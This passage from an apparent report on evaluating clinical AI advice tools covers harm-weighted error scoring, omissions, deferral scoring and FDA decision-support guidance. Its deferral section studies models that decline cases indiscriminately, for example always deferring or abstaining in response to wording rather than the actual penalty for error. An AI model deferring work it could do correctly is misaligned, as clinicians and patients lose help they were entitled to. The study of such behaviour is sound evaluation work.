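A harm-weighted score gives dangerous errors more weight, while accuracy counts all errors equally. In this invented example, a mild error counts 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25. The example uses the answers that retrieval changed in the test of 1,960 questions.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Total errors | Harm points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors retrieval corrected | 110 | 6 | 2 | 118 | 190 |
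| Errors retrieval introduced | 60 | 10 | 8 | 78 | 310 |

Accuracy still rises by 2 points, but the harm score rises by 120. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the harm score would fall by 24 points, so the choice of weights can determine whether harm appears to rise or fall. Clinicians and patients should agree on the weights before the test, and the report should give the number of errors at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

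Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Twenty-nine physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for appropriateness and for the harm that could result from wrongly taking or omitting them. The models' advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. These figures reflect what could happen if someone followed the advice directly, not actual injuries to patients.

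Harm ratings can also make tests with planted items more informative. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the harm of 246 misleading suggestions on a scale that ran up to death. The researchers could then check whether models resisted the most dangerous suggestions better than the milder ones.

### Measuring omissions

Checking an answer's statements can't reveal what the answer leaves out, so omissions need their own measure. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from bad advice separately, and omission harm was higher for all six models. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad advice. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because Anthropic's Opus marked the answers, and an Opus model also had the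 lowest omission score.

To count omissions, testers need a list of facts the answer should contain, such as Kim and colleagues' must-have statements. The omission rate is the share of those facts that the answer leaves out. Testers can apply the same harm weights to omissions as to other errors.

Making the list is harder for a patient's own record. Roberts and colleagues describe the usual method, pooling, in which testers run several different search systems and people judge the top results from each. If every system misses a relevant note, nobody judges it, so pooling tends to make coverage look better than it is. Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible for every hospital to do this for every new tool, and propose combining human and automated judgements. A hospital could have clinicians read a small sample of records in full and use the facts they find to check the combined judgements.

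### Scoring deferral

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that guesses can never score worse than one that defers. If it penalises only wrong answers, a model can get a perfect score by declining every case. A simple rule avoids both problems:

- right answer: +1
- wrong answer: −3
- deferral: 0

If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 3 × (1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. This is above zero only when p is more than 75%. The table shows four invented systems on 100 cases.

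| System | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every case | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Defers when unsure | 66 | 4 | 30 | 54 |
| Always defers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses among four options | 25 | 75 | 0 | −200 |

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm a mistake could cause. If a decision requires confidence t, the penalty is t / (1 − t), so a decision that requires 95% confidence has a penalty of 19. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, where a threshold of 85% means a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

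Deferral also uses a clinician's time and may delay treatment. Subtracting 0.2 points for each deferral would give the system that always defers a score of −20 and lower the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 70%.

This scoring rule changes the assessment of other results in this field. In "Decide, Ask, or Defer", Qwen made two fewer wrong diagnoses but also 27 fewer right ones when it could request more information. Under the rule, its score would fall from +9 to −12.

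A high deferral rate does not show that a model defers on the right cases. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied the +1, −3, 0 rule to 12 versions of four small open models answering general-knowledge questions. All 12 scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. An added instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But the rate hardly changed when the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models more cautious. They were responding to the wording, not to the penalty for a mistake. Larger models may do better, but a test should still report which cases a model defers and whether it defers more when the penalty for mistakes is higher.

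### What a clinician needs in order to check the advice

Under US law, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. The FDA is the US agency that regulates medical devices, and its guidance is not binding. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends that developers:

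- state the software's purpose and which clinicians and patients it is for;
- identify the information it needs about the patient, and how good that information must be;
- explain in plain language how it reaches recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies;
- show the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

Sources should be identifiable, and guidelines should have a date or version. In the FDA's view, software for urgent, critical decisions does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can make people follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

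A citation covers only a small part of this list. A link to the atrial fibrillation guideline would let the woman's doctor confirm its general advice on interacting drugs. To review the proposed dose, the doctor would also need to know which INR results the system had used and their dates, whether her kidney tests were missing, and how the system got from the guideline to a specific dose. The link also can't show a newer result that the search missed.

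Citations can also mislead. Kim and colleagues found that models often cited irrelevant passages, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often accepted a wrong answer when its source seemed convincing.

One of the guidance's examples, also in Innolitics' transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is close to a retrieval system. The software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for depression. It fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient, so the FDA would treat it as a device.

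The guidance covers which software counts as a device and sets no minimum accuracy. Meeting the fourth criterion would not show that retrieval improves a system's advice, so the tests with and without retrieved text are still needed.

### The cost of waiting

Patients may lose out if testing delays a tool that is better than their present care. If a tool would prevent one serious error in every 1,000 consultations, a six-month delay at a hospital with 20,000 consultations a month would leave 120 serious errors unprevented. The FDA's commissioner has a related concern and presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

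There is some evidence that delaying the use of AI tools could harm patients. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for cases from the benchmark, and the plans were better when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than following any of the models. But a patient without an AI tool usually still has a doctor, so the physicians' results are the fairer comparison. The physicians used only one model, through chat, so their results don't show whether adding retrieval would have helped.

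The argument for releasing the tool early assumes that it is better than current care, which the tests are meant to check. If the tool caused one serious error in every 1,000 consultations, releasing it six months early would add 120 serious errors. Retrieval has lowered the scores of strong models often enough that developers can't assume it will help.

Most of the tests are also quick. At the $0.25 per question that Cahoon and colleagues estimated for retrieval with Claude Opus 4.7, ten runs of 1,960 questions in both conditions would cost less than $10,000. Expert judgement takes longer, so hospitals should use it where mistakes would do the most harm. A tool that finds journal articles could go into use after the automated tests and a small expert review. A tool that proposes warfarin doses should also run for a while without showing its advice to clinicians, so that experts can compare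 that advice with the care patients receive. Its first users should then have a clear way to report errors, and the hospital should decide in advance what would justify switching the tool off.
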